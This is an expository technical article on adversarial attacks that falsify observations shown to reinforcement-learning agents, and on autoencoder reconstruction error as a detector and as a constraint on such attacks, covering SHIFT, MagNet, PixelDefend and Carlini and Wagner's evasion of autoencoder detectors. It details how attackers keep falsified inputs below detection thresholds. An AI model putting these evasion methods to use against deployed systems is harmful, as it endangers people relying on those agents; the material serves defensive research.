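# Realistic adversarial states in reinforcement learning: autoencoder reconstruction error as a constraint on attacks

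## Agents, falsified observations and autoencoders

In reinforcement learning, an adversarial state is a falsified observation that an attacker shows to a trained agent to make it act badly. The first such attacks kept the falsification very small so that it would go unnoticed. More recent work instead requires the falsified observation to look like one the environment could have produced. An attacker can measure that resemblance with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, because it tends to rebuild familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. Most of this research concerns agents that act on images, such as game screens or the view from a car's front camera.

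### The agent and its task

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the agent receives the state of its environment, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the action. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, usually written π. The return is the sum of the rewards from one episode, such as one game, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

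Freeway, an Atari game from 1981, is a convenient example because little happens in it. A chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, and a car that hits it knocks it back. *Freeway*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the game as a research environment, lists three actions (stay, move up, move down) and one point for each chicken that reaches the top of the screen, so the return is the number of crossings in a game. The state is the screen image, 210 by 160 pixels in colour. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the game in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced SHIFT, the attack in which an autoencoder's role as a constraint is easiest to see. They shrink the screen image to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and give the agent one image at a time. Without an attacker, their agent makes about 34 crossings a game.

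One more quantity matters, because both agents and attackers compute with it. The action-value function Q gives, for a state s and an action a, the return that the agent can expect from that point on if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards. In the standard definition, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, set out, later rewards count for less:

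Q^π(s, a) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | first state s, first action a ]

Here R₀, R₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the chicken stands just below a lane and a car is about to pass. Moving up might have a Q-value of 17.1 and staying put 17.9, since a collision delays the chicken by part of the time a crossing takes. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates a Q-value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so here it would wait.

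### The attack and what the attacker knows

A state perturbation attack changes what the agent sees but not the game itself. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier paper on defences by the same lead author, credits the first such attack to a 2017 paper by Sandy Huang and colleagues. At step t, the attacker observes the true state s_t and produces a perturbed state s̃_t. The agent chooses its action from s̃_t alone, but the next true state follows from s_t and that action. If the attacker paints over the approaching car, the agent sees an open lane and moves up, and the real car hits the chicken. The attacker tries to minimise the return of the victim, which is the trained agent together with any defence it uses.

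Because the agent sees one state but acts in another, many attacks try to minimise Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action that the policy π chooses from the false state s̃. In the example above, a successful perturbed state swaps an action worth 17.9 for one worth 17.1. The loss is small for a single step, but the attacker can inflict it again at the next car. Sun and Zheng point out that, once the victim's policy is fixed, choosing the perturbed states is itself a reinforcement learning problem. An attacker can therefore train a second agent whose actions are falsified screens and whose reward is the victim's losses.

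Sun, Liu and colleagues make generous assumptions about what the attacker has, and call the result the worst case. The attacker

- sees the true state in real time,
- knows the victim's policy and every defence in use,
- has a clean copy of the environment in which to collect data and train models.

To replace the picture before the agent reads it, the attacker must have access to a point between the sensor and the policy, and Sun and Zheng name faults in sensors and communication channels as the way in. In practice, the attacker also needs a copy of the network, since most of these attacks use its gradients (the direction in which each pixel would have to change to alter the output). The computation must finish before the next frame is due. Someone with that much access to a real vehicle could cut the camera feed instead, and would prefer a subtle falsification only if an obvious one would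 end the attack early.

Researchers make these assumptions because a defence that survives a very strong attacker should also survive weaker ones. An attack that succeeds under them exposes a weakness in the agent, but does not show how likely anyone is to exploit it outside a laboratory. During an attack, the agent never sees the true state, so it cannot compare it with the falsified observation.

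### Norm-bounded attacks

In the oldest and most common attacks, the perturbed state may differ from the true one by at most a fixed budget ε, measured by a norm, which expresses the size of a change as a single number. For images, this is usually the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 1/255 then lets the attacker change every pixel by one grey level, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

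The idea came from image classification, where tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this sensitivity to the way networks depend on local gradients and amplify small differences from layer to layer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) exploits it. The attack starts from the true picture, or close to it, and computes how a small change in each pixel would affect a score of how badly the victim chooses. It shifts all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed limit, and repeats. The simplest gradient attack that Schott and colleagues describe takes only one such step.

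Falsifying observations works extremely well against undefended agents. A DQN agent that Sun and Zheng trained on Freeway made 34 crossings in a clean game and none under PGD with a budget of 1/255. They also mention that an agent that always moves forward, whatever is on the screen, makes about 21 crossings, so the attacked agent would have done far better by ignoring its input.

The budget is usually treated as a measure of stealth. Sun and Zheng, for example, impose it "to limit the attacker's capability and avoid being detected". This makes sense for a person comparing two photographs, since nobody can see a difference of one grey level. It fits a reinforcement learning agent less well, because the budget limits the distance between the perturbed state and the true state, and the agent has no access to the true state. The agent can only check whether the current image looks normal, and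 perhaps whether it follows from the previous ones. A perturbed state can be close to the true state and still fail either check.

The budget also restricts what the attacker can depict. An image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so if every pixel changes by 1/255, the length is √7,056 × 1/255 = 84/255, or about 0.33. With a budget of 15/255, an attacker can reach at most fifteen times that length, about 4.9.

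If a car covers 4 by 8 pixels and differs from the road by half the grey scale, erasing it changes 32 pixels by 0.5 each, which has a Euclidean length of √32 × 0.5, or about 2.8. This is a smaller overall change than the noise that the larger budget permits, but it is far outside that budget because each of the 32 pixels moves by more than 127 grey levels and the budget allows 15. The maximum norm allows an attacker to add faint noise over the whole screen but rules out a strong change in one place, which moving or removing an object nearly always requires.

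The same is true in a more lifelike setting, a driving simulator where Sun and colleagues applied PGD with a budget of 15/255 to the car's front view. The noise was plainly visible, but the pedestrians at the crossing had not moved. A budget of this size can, however, erase an object that barely stands out from its background. And where the state is a short list of numbers, such as a position on a map, a small change often produces another valid position. Sun and Zheng suspect that this is why the defences they compared did badly on a simple navigation task. For agents that act on pixels, though, norm-bounded noise mostly leaves the scene unchanged and exploits the network's oversensitivity to the noise.

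### Plausible observations and the autoencoder

There are 256 to the power of 7,056 possible grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, and practically all of them look like static. The screens that Freeway draws are a tiny subset, because a few numbers, chiefly the positions of the chicken and the cars, determine the whole picture. Researchers call such a subset the data manifold. A change that leads away from it, such as adding noise to every pixel, is called off-manifold. An on-manifold change leads along it to another plausible screen, as moving a car two lengths further along its lane roughly does.

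Sun and Zheng use Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, as an example. A white bar on the Pong screen stays the same throughout play, with a grey value of 236 out of 255. A PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 turns it into a patchwork of values between 221 and 251, which the game would never display. They conclude that perturbed states made with bounded pixel noise are mostly "invalid", meaning that no sequence of moves could lead to them.

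An autoencoder offers a practical way to spot such pictures. Its encoder compresses the 7,056 pixel values into a much shorter list of numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the picture from that list. Training uses only clean observations and adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original. Because the list is too short to copy every pixel, the network has to rely on what clean screens have in common. The reconstruction error is the distance between the original picture and the rebuilt one. Sun and colleagues use the Euclidean distance, ‖s − AE(s)‖₂, where AE(s) is the rebuilt version of s. They expect the error to be markedly higher for unrealistic inputs, since the autoencoder has never learned to rebuild them. Training does not guarantee this, because its objective covers only the error on clean screens.

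A defender can use the reconstruction error as a detector by choosing a threshold and raising an alarm whenever an observation's error exceeds it. An alarm on a falsified observation is a true alarm, and an alarm on a clean observation is a false alarm. The defender needs only clean data to set the false alarm rate. If 99% of clean observations have errors below the threshold, about 1 in 100 clean observations will raise a false alarm.

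False alarms add up when an agent makes many decisions. A game of Freeway lasts two minutes and sixteen seconds. At 60 frames a second and one decision every four frames, the agent makes about 2,000 decisions, so a 1% false alarm rate produces about 20 false alarms in a game without an attack. These would probably come in bunches, because neighbouring screens look alike. A defender who can tolerate only one false alarm a game has to raise the threshold until just 1 clean screen in 2,000 exceeds it. The higher threshold also lets more falsified screens through. How many more depends on the attack, which the defender usually hasn't seen beforehand.

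Even a perfect detector of this type would miss replayed observations, because it checks only whether each picture is plausible on its own. If an attacker records a genuine screen and plays it back a minute later, the autoencoder reconstructs it as accurately as before, even though the real cars are now elsewhere.

Recording and replaying screens is crude, and an attacker can now generate new ones as needed with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from pictures. Its makers gradually add random noise to clean examples until only noise remains, and train the network to undo each step. The trained network can then work backwards from pure noise to a new picture that resembles the examples, or from a slightly corrupted picture to a clean one.

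Sun and Zheng's defence uses a diffusion model to clean each observation before the agent acts on it, and the agent plans for the worst of the cleaned candidates. On Freeway, one version made about 29 crossings both with no attack and under PGD at every budget they tried, up to 15/255. The noise that had reduced an undefended agent to zero crossings was off-manifold, and the defence removed most of its effect by moving the observations back towards the manifold.

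An attacker who knows about such defences has good reason to stay on the manifold from the start. Anyone with a copy of the autoencoder can compute a picture's reconstruction error before the victim sees it and adjust the picture until the error falls, as SHIFT does while a diffusion model generates the false screen. The attacker then no longer needs the budget and can remove or move cars, as long as the result still scores as an ordinary screen. How does replacing the budget with the detector's score as the constraint affect the victim's return and the chance of catching the attack?

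## Theory: what reconstruction error measures and what a penalty on it does

The answer depends on which changes to a picture raise its reconstruction error. For the simplest kind of autoencoder, we can work this out exactly in a few lines of arithmetic.

### The linear case

A linear autoencoder compresses and rebuilds a picture using only weighted sums. The best such network gives the same result as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of data varies most. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) explains that if the compressed list (the code) holds k numbers, the network replaces each picture with the nearest point in the flat, k-dimensional space that the top k directions span.

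Suppose each picture has two pixels, which always have the same value as each other in clean data. The clean pictures then lie on a diagonal line, so one number is enough to encode each of them. The encoder averages the two pixels, and the decoder writes the average into both.

Starting from the true state (0.5, 0.5), an attacker could add 0.2 to both pixels, or add 0.2 to the first and subtract 0.2 from the second. Each change has a length of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.283, and moves each pixel by 0.2, so a norm budget allows both or neither. But the autoencoder reconstructs (0.7, 0.7) exactly, with an error of 0, and turns (0.7, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.5), with an error of about 0.283.

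The same holds in any number of dimensions. Any change d is the sum of a part d_on that runs along the flat space and a part d_off at right angles to it. If the true state lies in the space, the reconstruction error of the perturbed state is |d_off|, its distance from the space. d_on adds nothing to the error, however long it is. When Sun and colleagues call a state realistic, they have this kind of distance in mind, and they approximate it with the reconstruction error.

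But the flat space is larger than the set of clean pictures. If clean pixels only range from 0.3 to 0.7, the picture (1, 1) is brighter than anything in the data and still has an error of 0. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA, and a linear autoencoder that has reached its optimum, perfectly reconstruct some inputs arbitrarily far from every training example. Pixel values stop at 0 and 1, which limits the distance for real images, but the limit is large. An all-black and an all-white image of 84 by 84 pixels are 84 units apart, whereas erasing the car in the earlier example is a change of 2.8.

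A linear autoencoder that rebuilds two Freeway screens perfectly also rebuilds their average perfectly. In that average, every car that moved between the two screens appears twice, half faded, which never happens in the game. The set of real screens is curved, so any flat space that contains it also contains many images the game never draws.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 PCA directions are needed to capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of natural images at about 10 or 24, depending on the estimator. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that PCA keeps many of its directions to cover the manifold's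 curvature. An attacker can follow those directions off the manifold without increasing the reconstruction error.

### Curved data and the slope of the density

A nonlinear autoencoder can follow the bends, but its flexibility has to be limited, because a network that copies its input has an error of 0 on everything and detects nothing. One way to limit it is to use a short code. Another is to add random noise to each clean picture and train the network to recover the clean version, which makes it a denoising autoencoder.

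Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what such a network computes. Write p(x) for the density of the clean data, which expresses how common pictures close to x are, and σ² for the variance of the noise on each pixel. Many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy picture x. The reply with the smallest expected squared error is their average, with more weight on pictures that are common and on pictures close to x. This average lies on the side of x where clean pictures are more common. For small σ, the rebuilt picture r(x) satisfies

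r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇ log p(x)

The term ∇ log p(x), called the score, points in the direction where the log density rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The reconstruction error is the length of r(x) − x, so it measures how steep the log density is at x, not how low it is.

On data with a single ridge, steepness works well as a measure of distance. Let the two-pixel pictures follow a normal distribution around (0.5, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.2 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it, and let the training noise have σ = 0.05. In a direction where the data have variance v, the best denoiser removes the fraction σ²/(v + σ²) of any displacement from the mean, a special case of a formula that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive in *Denoising as Projection*. It removes about 6% along the diagonal and 96% across it. The two changes of length 0.283 then have errors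 of 0.017 and 0.272, close to the 0 and 0.283 of the linear autoencoder. (The approximation above requires σ to be small compared with the thickness of the data, which it isn't here. For larger noise, the same relation holds exactly if p is replaced by the density after blurring it with the noise.)

When the data have several dense regions, reconstruction error can also be low between them, because the slope of the density is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. The error was close to zero on the spiral, but it was also low halfway between neighbouring arms, where there were no data. This has to happen somewhere between any two dense regions, because the residual points towards the first region on one side and towards the second on the other, so it must vanish or turn in between.

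Suppose a pixel in clean screens is either road, at 0.2, or car, at 0.8, equally often. The value 0.5 never occurs, but by symmetry its best reconstruction is also 0.5, so the error is 0. An attacker who lowers the error step by step can end up there. If the pixel starts at 0.55 and the training noise was moderate, the network's reconstruction is closer to 0.8, so replacing the pixel with its reconstruction would move it towards a car. Gradient descent on the error would instead move it down to 0.5, because the error shrinks in that direction. Minimising the reconstruction error is therefore different from moving to a more probable picture, although the two agree close to the manifold.

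These results assume an ideal network with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect training. Alain and Bengio note that too much training noise makes the network learn a blurred version of the density, while too little leaves it untrained away from the manifold, where it can behave strangely and even pull inputs towards places with no data. Their proofs cover denoising autoencoders and the closely related contractive autoencoders. They believe the reasoning extends to regularised autoencoders in general, which would include those with a short code, but they don't prove it. For a detector like the one in SHIFT, which Sun and colleagues describe as trained solely on clean states, the theory therefore indicates what the error probably measures but doesn't guarantee it.

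### Why most perturbations leave the manifold

A penalty on reconstruction error makes a difference to an attacker because, in high dimensions, nearly all changes to an image lead away from the manifold. Random noise spreads its squared length evenly over all n directions in the space of images, and only d of them run along a d-dimensional manifold, so the part of the noise along the manifold has about √(d/n) of the total length. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (Permenter and Yuan, 2023) uses this to explain why a denoiser that returns the original picture acts almost like a projection, which is a move to the nearest point on the manifold.

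If eleven numbers determine a Freeway screen, one for the chicken and one for each lane, then the on-manifold part of random noise has √(11/7,056), or about 0.04, of the noise's length. Random noise of one grey level per pixel has a length of 0.33, so its on-manifold part would be only about 0.013, far too small to move a car on the screen.

Adversarial noise follows the victim's gradient rather than a random direction, so the argument also needs a reason why this gradient should point off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues give one for the simple case of a two-layer network that classifies data lying in a flat subspace. The weights start out random. Since no training example has any component outside the subspace, training never changes the parts of the first-layer weights that point out of it. The network therefore keeps its initial random sensitivity to changes in those directions, however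 well it learns its task.

They prove that, with high probability, the off-manifold gradient is at least √(kℓ/(2mn)), where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the n input dimensions lie outside the subspace. With half the units active and nearly all dimensions outside, this is about 0.5. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a small step in the off-manifold directions is enough to change the network's answer. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or Q-values, although their experiments suggest that similar effects occur in deeper networks.

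Measurements on synthetic data are consistent with this. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), 88% to 97% of the perturbations from a one-step gradient attack lay within 10 degrees of the directions at right angles to the manifold, as the number of such directions ranged from 1 to 500. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) finds that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension grows, but does not establish whether the geometry or the network design is responsible.

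The argument doesn't hold when an agent's state is a position on a map, because both coordinates can vary freely. In that case d equals n, so there is no off-manifold direction.

Permenter and Yuan's theorem also requires the noise to be small compared with the manifold's reach, the largest distance from the manifold within which every picture has a unique nearest point on it. Shifting the 4 by 8 pixel car from the earlier example by one pixel changes eight pixels by 0.5, a length of 1.4, so the midpoint between two genuine screens may be only 0.7 from either. Noise at a budget of 15/255 can have a length of 4.9. Such noise will usually still look more like noise than like a shifted car, but the theorem no longer applies.

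The argument is also weaker when the victim is robust. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the off-manifold gradient. Some defences for agents train the policy to respond smoothly to small changes, so an attacker should gain less from noise.

Most importantly, the argument is about typical changes, and an attacker can choose an atypical one. Among thousands of dimensions, very few changes stay on the manifold. Moving a car along its lane is one of them, and random noise would almost never produce it. A generator trained on clean screens produces almost only on-manifold changes.

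### A worked example of the penalty

A small calculation shows how these pieces fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature.

Let g be the gradient of the harm to the victim, so that a small change d to the observation adds about g·d. Two things hold the attacker back, a charge for the size of the change and a charge for its squared reconstruction error, which in the linear case is |d_off|². The attacker maximises

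g·d − (m/2)|d|² − L|d_off|²

A large m acts like a tight size limit and a large L like a strict detector. Setting the derivative to zero along the manifold and across it gives

d_on = g_on / m  and  d_off = g_off / (m + 2L)

The weight L appears only in the off-manifold part. The attacker's gain is g·d = g_on²/m + g_off²/(m + 2L), and the error is |d_off|. Let the victim be three times as sensitive off the manifold as along it, with g_on = 1 and g_off = 3.

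| Size charge m | Error charge L | On-manifold move | Reconstruction error | Total displacement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Without a penalty on reconstruction error, the attack is the ordinary norm-bounded one, and 0.9 of its gain of 1.0 comes from the off-manifold part. A penalty with L = 10 cuts the error to a third, but it also cuts the gain to 0.4. However strict the penalty, the gain can't fall below the 0.1 that comes from the small on-manifold move.

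With a looser size limit, m = 1, the attacker can recover the lost gain even when L = 50. The gain is then 1.09, slightly more than the original attack achieved, with a tenth of the reconstruction error. The displacement has grown from 0.32 to 1.0, but nearly all of it runs along the manifold, so the attack now presents a different scene instead of adding noise. The larger displacement helps only a defender who has some independent information about the true state.

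The formula can overstate how much the penalty weakens an attack, because it assumes that harm keeps growing in proportion to the change. In practice, the victim chooses among a few actions, and once it has picked the worst of them, a stronger perturbation does no further damage at that step. With m = 1 and L = 0, the formula gives a gain of 10, which suggests that the strict detector removes nearly nine tenths of the harm possible under the looser limit. But if the worst action does 1.0 of harm, both attacks reach that maximum and the penalty makes no difference. The penalty therefore weakens attacks considerably when the size limit is tight. It has little effect once large on-manifold moves are allowed, provided that some plausible scene leads the victim to a bad action.

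This condition does not always hold. On an empty stretch of road, the correct action may be the same for every plausible scene nearby, so g_on is zero until the attacker reaches a different kind of scene, such as one with a car in it. The gain then jumps, and an attacker who only follows gradients may never find it. The manifold also bends over a displacement of 1.0, so a straight step that starts along it would leave it. A diffusion model helps with both problems because it can generate a distant but ordinary scene directly.

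Squaring the error in the penalty also makes some difference. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the error, so the attacker always keeps a little off-manifold noise. Sun and colleagues penalize the unsquared error, and in the linear case the gradient of that penalty stays the same size until the error reaches zero. With a weight λ on the unsquared error, the best off-manifold move is (g_off − λ)/m, or zero if λ exceeds g_off. For g_off = 3 and m = 10, a weight of 2 leaves an error of 0.1, and a weight of 3 or more removes it.

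In a diffusion-based attack, each denoising step already pulls the image towards the manifold, even without a penalty on reconstruction error. Zhang and colleagues study how denoising interacts with the gradient of an objective, though in planning and design problems rather than attacks. They show that the usual method, which applies the gradient after the denoising step, can push samples off the manifold. They instead apply the gradient first and then denoise, so that the denoiser acts as an approximate projection onto the manifold.

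The flat case shows why the order matters. Suppose each step closes 10% of the gap between the current picture and its denoised version, and the gradient adds 0.01 × g_off off the manifold. If the gradient comes last, the off-manifold part settles where the two effects balance, at 0.01 × 3 / 0.1 = 0.3. If the gradient comes first, the denoised version lies in the flat space regardless of the gradient, and the off-manifold part shrinks by 10% a step, to about 4% of its initial size after 30 steps. Putting the gradient first can therefore remove some of the off-manifold change that the penalty would otherwise have to limit, at least with an exact denoiser, which Zhang and colleagues assume.

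### Low error without realism

In the worked example, the reconstruction error equals the distance from the manifold. With real autoencoders, the two differ, and an attacker benefits when the error is smaller than the distance.

An autoencoder can reconstruct any image its decoder can produce, as long as the encoder maps the image back to the same code. The training objective doesn't require that the environment can produce that image too. Bouman and Heskes show how this mismatch arises with ReLUs, the units in most current networks, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and may reconstruct inputs well outside the data's range. Units that level off at high and low inputs reduce this problem, but in the experiments they still produced low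 errors between two clusters of data.

Bouman and Heskes also tested autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, using a code of only two numbers. They decoded a grid of codes into pictures and measured each picture's reconstruction error. For a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, one decoded picture had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training picture was 8.47. The decoded picture shared some strokes with the training digits but didn't look like any of them. A network trained on 0 and 1 gave an error of 0.022 for a blend of the two, while its lowest error for genuine digits was 1.61. These low errors occurred despite the very short code, which is often suggested as a remedy.

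The failures depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and some regions of low error vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. One of these regions contained slanted 1s, which were rare but valid digits. Such patchy blind spots may hardly matter if anomalies arise by accident, but an attacker looks for them on purpose, and researchers have defeated autoencoder detectors with searches of this kind. Bouman and Heskes recommend that defenders run such a search before trusting a detector. In a diffusion-based attack, the generated picture starts out close to real screens, so blind spots near the manifold are probably more useful to the attacker than distant ones.

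*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states that reconstruction error should ideally rise as the density of the training data falls. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) attributes missed anomalies to networks that can reconstruct too wide a range of inputs. It also identifies the opposite fault, in which a network loses some of the variation in normal data. A detector with that fault would raise false alarms on clean screens, so restricting a network to catch more anomalies risks causing more false alarms.

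Small objects pose a separate problem. The training objective sums squared differences over all pixels, whether or not they matter for the agent's decision. Suppose the ball in Pong covers 2 by 2 pixels and differs from the background by 0.6. Leaving it out of the reconstruction produces an error of √(4 × 0.6²), or 1.2. An inaccuracy of four grey levels in every pixel, too small to notice, produces an error of 1.3. An autoencoder with a short code can therefore do well on its objective while dropping or smearing the object the agent has to track.

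If the network leaves the ball out of its reconstruction, every clean screen with a ball has an error of at least 1.2, and the defender has to set the threshold above that. Erasing the ball then lowers the error, because the network reconstructs the altered screen better than the real one. A defender could also raise an alarm when the error is too low, but moving the ball elsewhere leaves the error at 1.2 and passes both checks. The same could happen with a distant pedestrian in a camera image. How often it happens depends on the network. Nonlinear autoencoders don't have to rank features by variance as PCA does, and *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes data in which they find a direction that a linear autoencoder misses entirely.

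Finally, a detector that scores single frames misses more than replayed screens. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of a realistic state ignores how frames follow one another. When their attack removes a pedestrian from a crossing, the frame shows an ordinary empty crossing, and only the earlier frames show that someone has vanished. A defender can choose to score several frames together. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors in reinforcement learning, notes that the input to an autoencoder can be one state, a transition or a window of several steps.

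Suppose a car moves one pixel per step, so its clean pairs of successive positions, such as (40, 41), lie on a line. If the attacker shows the car at 40 and then at 44, both frames are plausible alone, but the pair lies 3/√2, or about 2.1 pixels, off the line, and an autoencoder trained on pairs could detect the jump. If the attacker then continues from the false position, showing the car at 45, 46 and so on, later pairs are back on the line. With a window of four frames, three successive windows contain the jump, and the detector has to flag at least one of them.

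## Experiments on autoencoder detectors outside reinforcement learning

Researchers can test two predictions of the theory without an agent. An attack that ignores the detector should raise the reconstruction error, because most changes to an image move it off the manifold. An attacker who knows the detector should be able to keep the error low and still do harm, though with more effort. Experiments on both predictions began in 2017 with image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "cat" or "7" to a picture. An adversarial example for a classifier is a picture with a small change that makes the classifier choose the wrong label, although a person would still choose the right one.

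### Attacks that ignore the detector

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) protects classifiers with autoencoders trained only on clean images. Some of these, the detectors, flag images with high reconstruction error, which should catch those far from the manifold of clean images. Another, the reformer, replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction before classification, which should move images near the manifold back to it.

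They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. On MNIST, they set the thresholds so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5% for the detector based on reconstruction error. One of the attacks, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The version that measures this change by Euclidean length fooled the unprotected classifiers every time. With MagNet in place, it failed on 99.5% of the MNIST images and 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 images. The attacker in this test knew the classifier but did not account for MagNet.

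Meng and Chen counted an attack as a failure if a detector rejected the image or the classifier labelled the reformed image correctly, so these figures are not detection rates. Which defence worked depended on the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how confidently the classifier must assign the wrong label, and higher confidence requires larger changes. At high confidence, the detectors stopped most attacks. At low confidence, they missed many, but the reformer restored the correct labels. At intermediate confidence on CIFAR-10, neither the detectors nor the reformer worked at its best, and their combined success rate dipped but stayed above 80%.

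Attacks with a fixed budget followed the same pattern. MagNet stopped 76.3% of the images from a gradient attack on CIFAR-10 when changes were limited to a Euclidean length of 0.25, and 83.3% when the limit was 0.5. A slightly perturbed image can therefore lie off the manifold and still have an ordinary reconstruction error. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added two detectors with greater sensitivity, which compare the classifier's output on an image with its output on the reconstruction. The whole defence lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 90.6% to 86.8%.

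Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured implausibility more directly. They trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel's value from the pixels before it, on clean images. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the actual pixel values yields a probability for the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The test counts how many of the N training images are no more probable than the new image. If the count is T, the result is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images, a new image that ranks above only 49 of them scores about 0.001, which is strong evidence that it doesn't belong with the training images.

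On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255, using four attacks and random noise. All five noticeably lowered the probabilities that the PixelCNN assigned to the images, although it had been trained only on unaltered ones. The test based on these probabilities worked especially well for attacks that used most of the allowed change. It separated clean images less sharply from those altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack and one other, which both look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The results are presented as curves over all thresholds, not as a single detection rate.

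Such a test detects departures from the training manifold whether or not they harm the classifier. Random noise and an iterative gradient attack with the same budget both moved images well outside the training distribution, but a classifier with 92% accuracy on clean images still reached 87% under the noise and fell to zero under the attack. A noisy camera might therefore set off the test as readily as an attacker. Song and colleagues also note that the PixelCNN detects changes that lower an image's probability much more easily than changes that raise it.

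So the first prediction holds for these attacks, although very small perturbations are harder to detect. But the attackers had no reason to keep the reconstruction error low.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

Meng and Chen did not expect MagNet to withstand an attacker who knew all its parameters. When they aimed Carlini and Wagner's attack at a classifier together with a known reformer, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.1%. They proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each image, so that the attacker would not know which to fool. With eight reformers, an attack on one left accuracy above 90% whenever the defender used another. Since the defender picks the targeted reformer an eighth of the time, average accuracy was about 81%.

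That test left out the detectors, because the attack software could handle only one network at a time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, put them back. They assumed that the attacker knows how MagNet works but not the parameters of the defender's autoencoders. The attacker trains 32 autoencoders of their own and searches for an altered image x′ of the original x that fools them all. The search minimises

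‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier loss) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The first term keeps the change small. The second is large until the classifier mislabels the reformed image. In the third, Dⱼ(x′) is detector j's score for the image, such as its reconstruction error, and τⱼ is that detector's threshold. This term penalized reconstruction error eight years before SHIFT, but it drops to zero once the image passes. The image therefore only has to be plausible enough to pass, and the term doesn't penalize off-manifold changes that keep the score below the threshold.

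The defender then tested the images with 16 autoencoders that the attacker had never seen. Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each collection and chose the wrong label at random for each image.

| Images | Defence | Attack success | Mean length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

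MagNet forced the attacker to make changes that were 37% longer on the digits and 50% longer on the photographs, but it did not prevent the attack. The changes were still tiny. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, a length of 0.45 is about two grey levels per value, compared with 1.4 without the defence.

The result differs from Meng and Chen's 81% mainly because Carlini and Wagner's attack had to meet stricter requirements. Meng and Chen's images had to fool only one autoencoder, by any margin, while Carlini and Wagner's had to fool 32 at once with some room to spare. The thresholds were also stricter than the defender's and would have rejected 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. An attacker who trains on similar data can therefore use their own autoencoder as a stand-in for the defender's. In this experiment, though, the attacker's autoencoders closely resembled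 the defender's because both sides used the same design.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a defence that moves images back to the manifold with a different kind of network. This correction helps only if the result is close to the original image, and APE-GAN sometimes moved attacked images further away. In one comparison, the average distance from the original was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 after correction, and faint lines became more pronounced.

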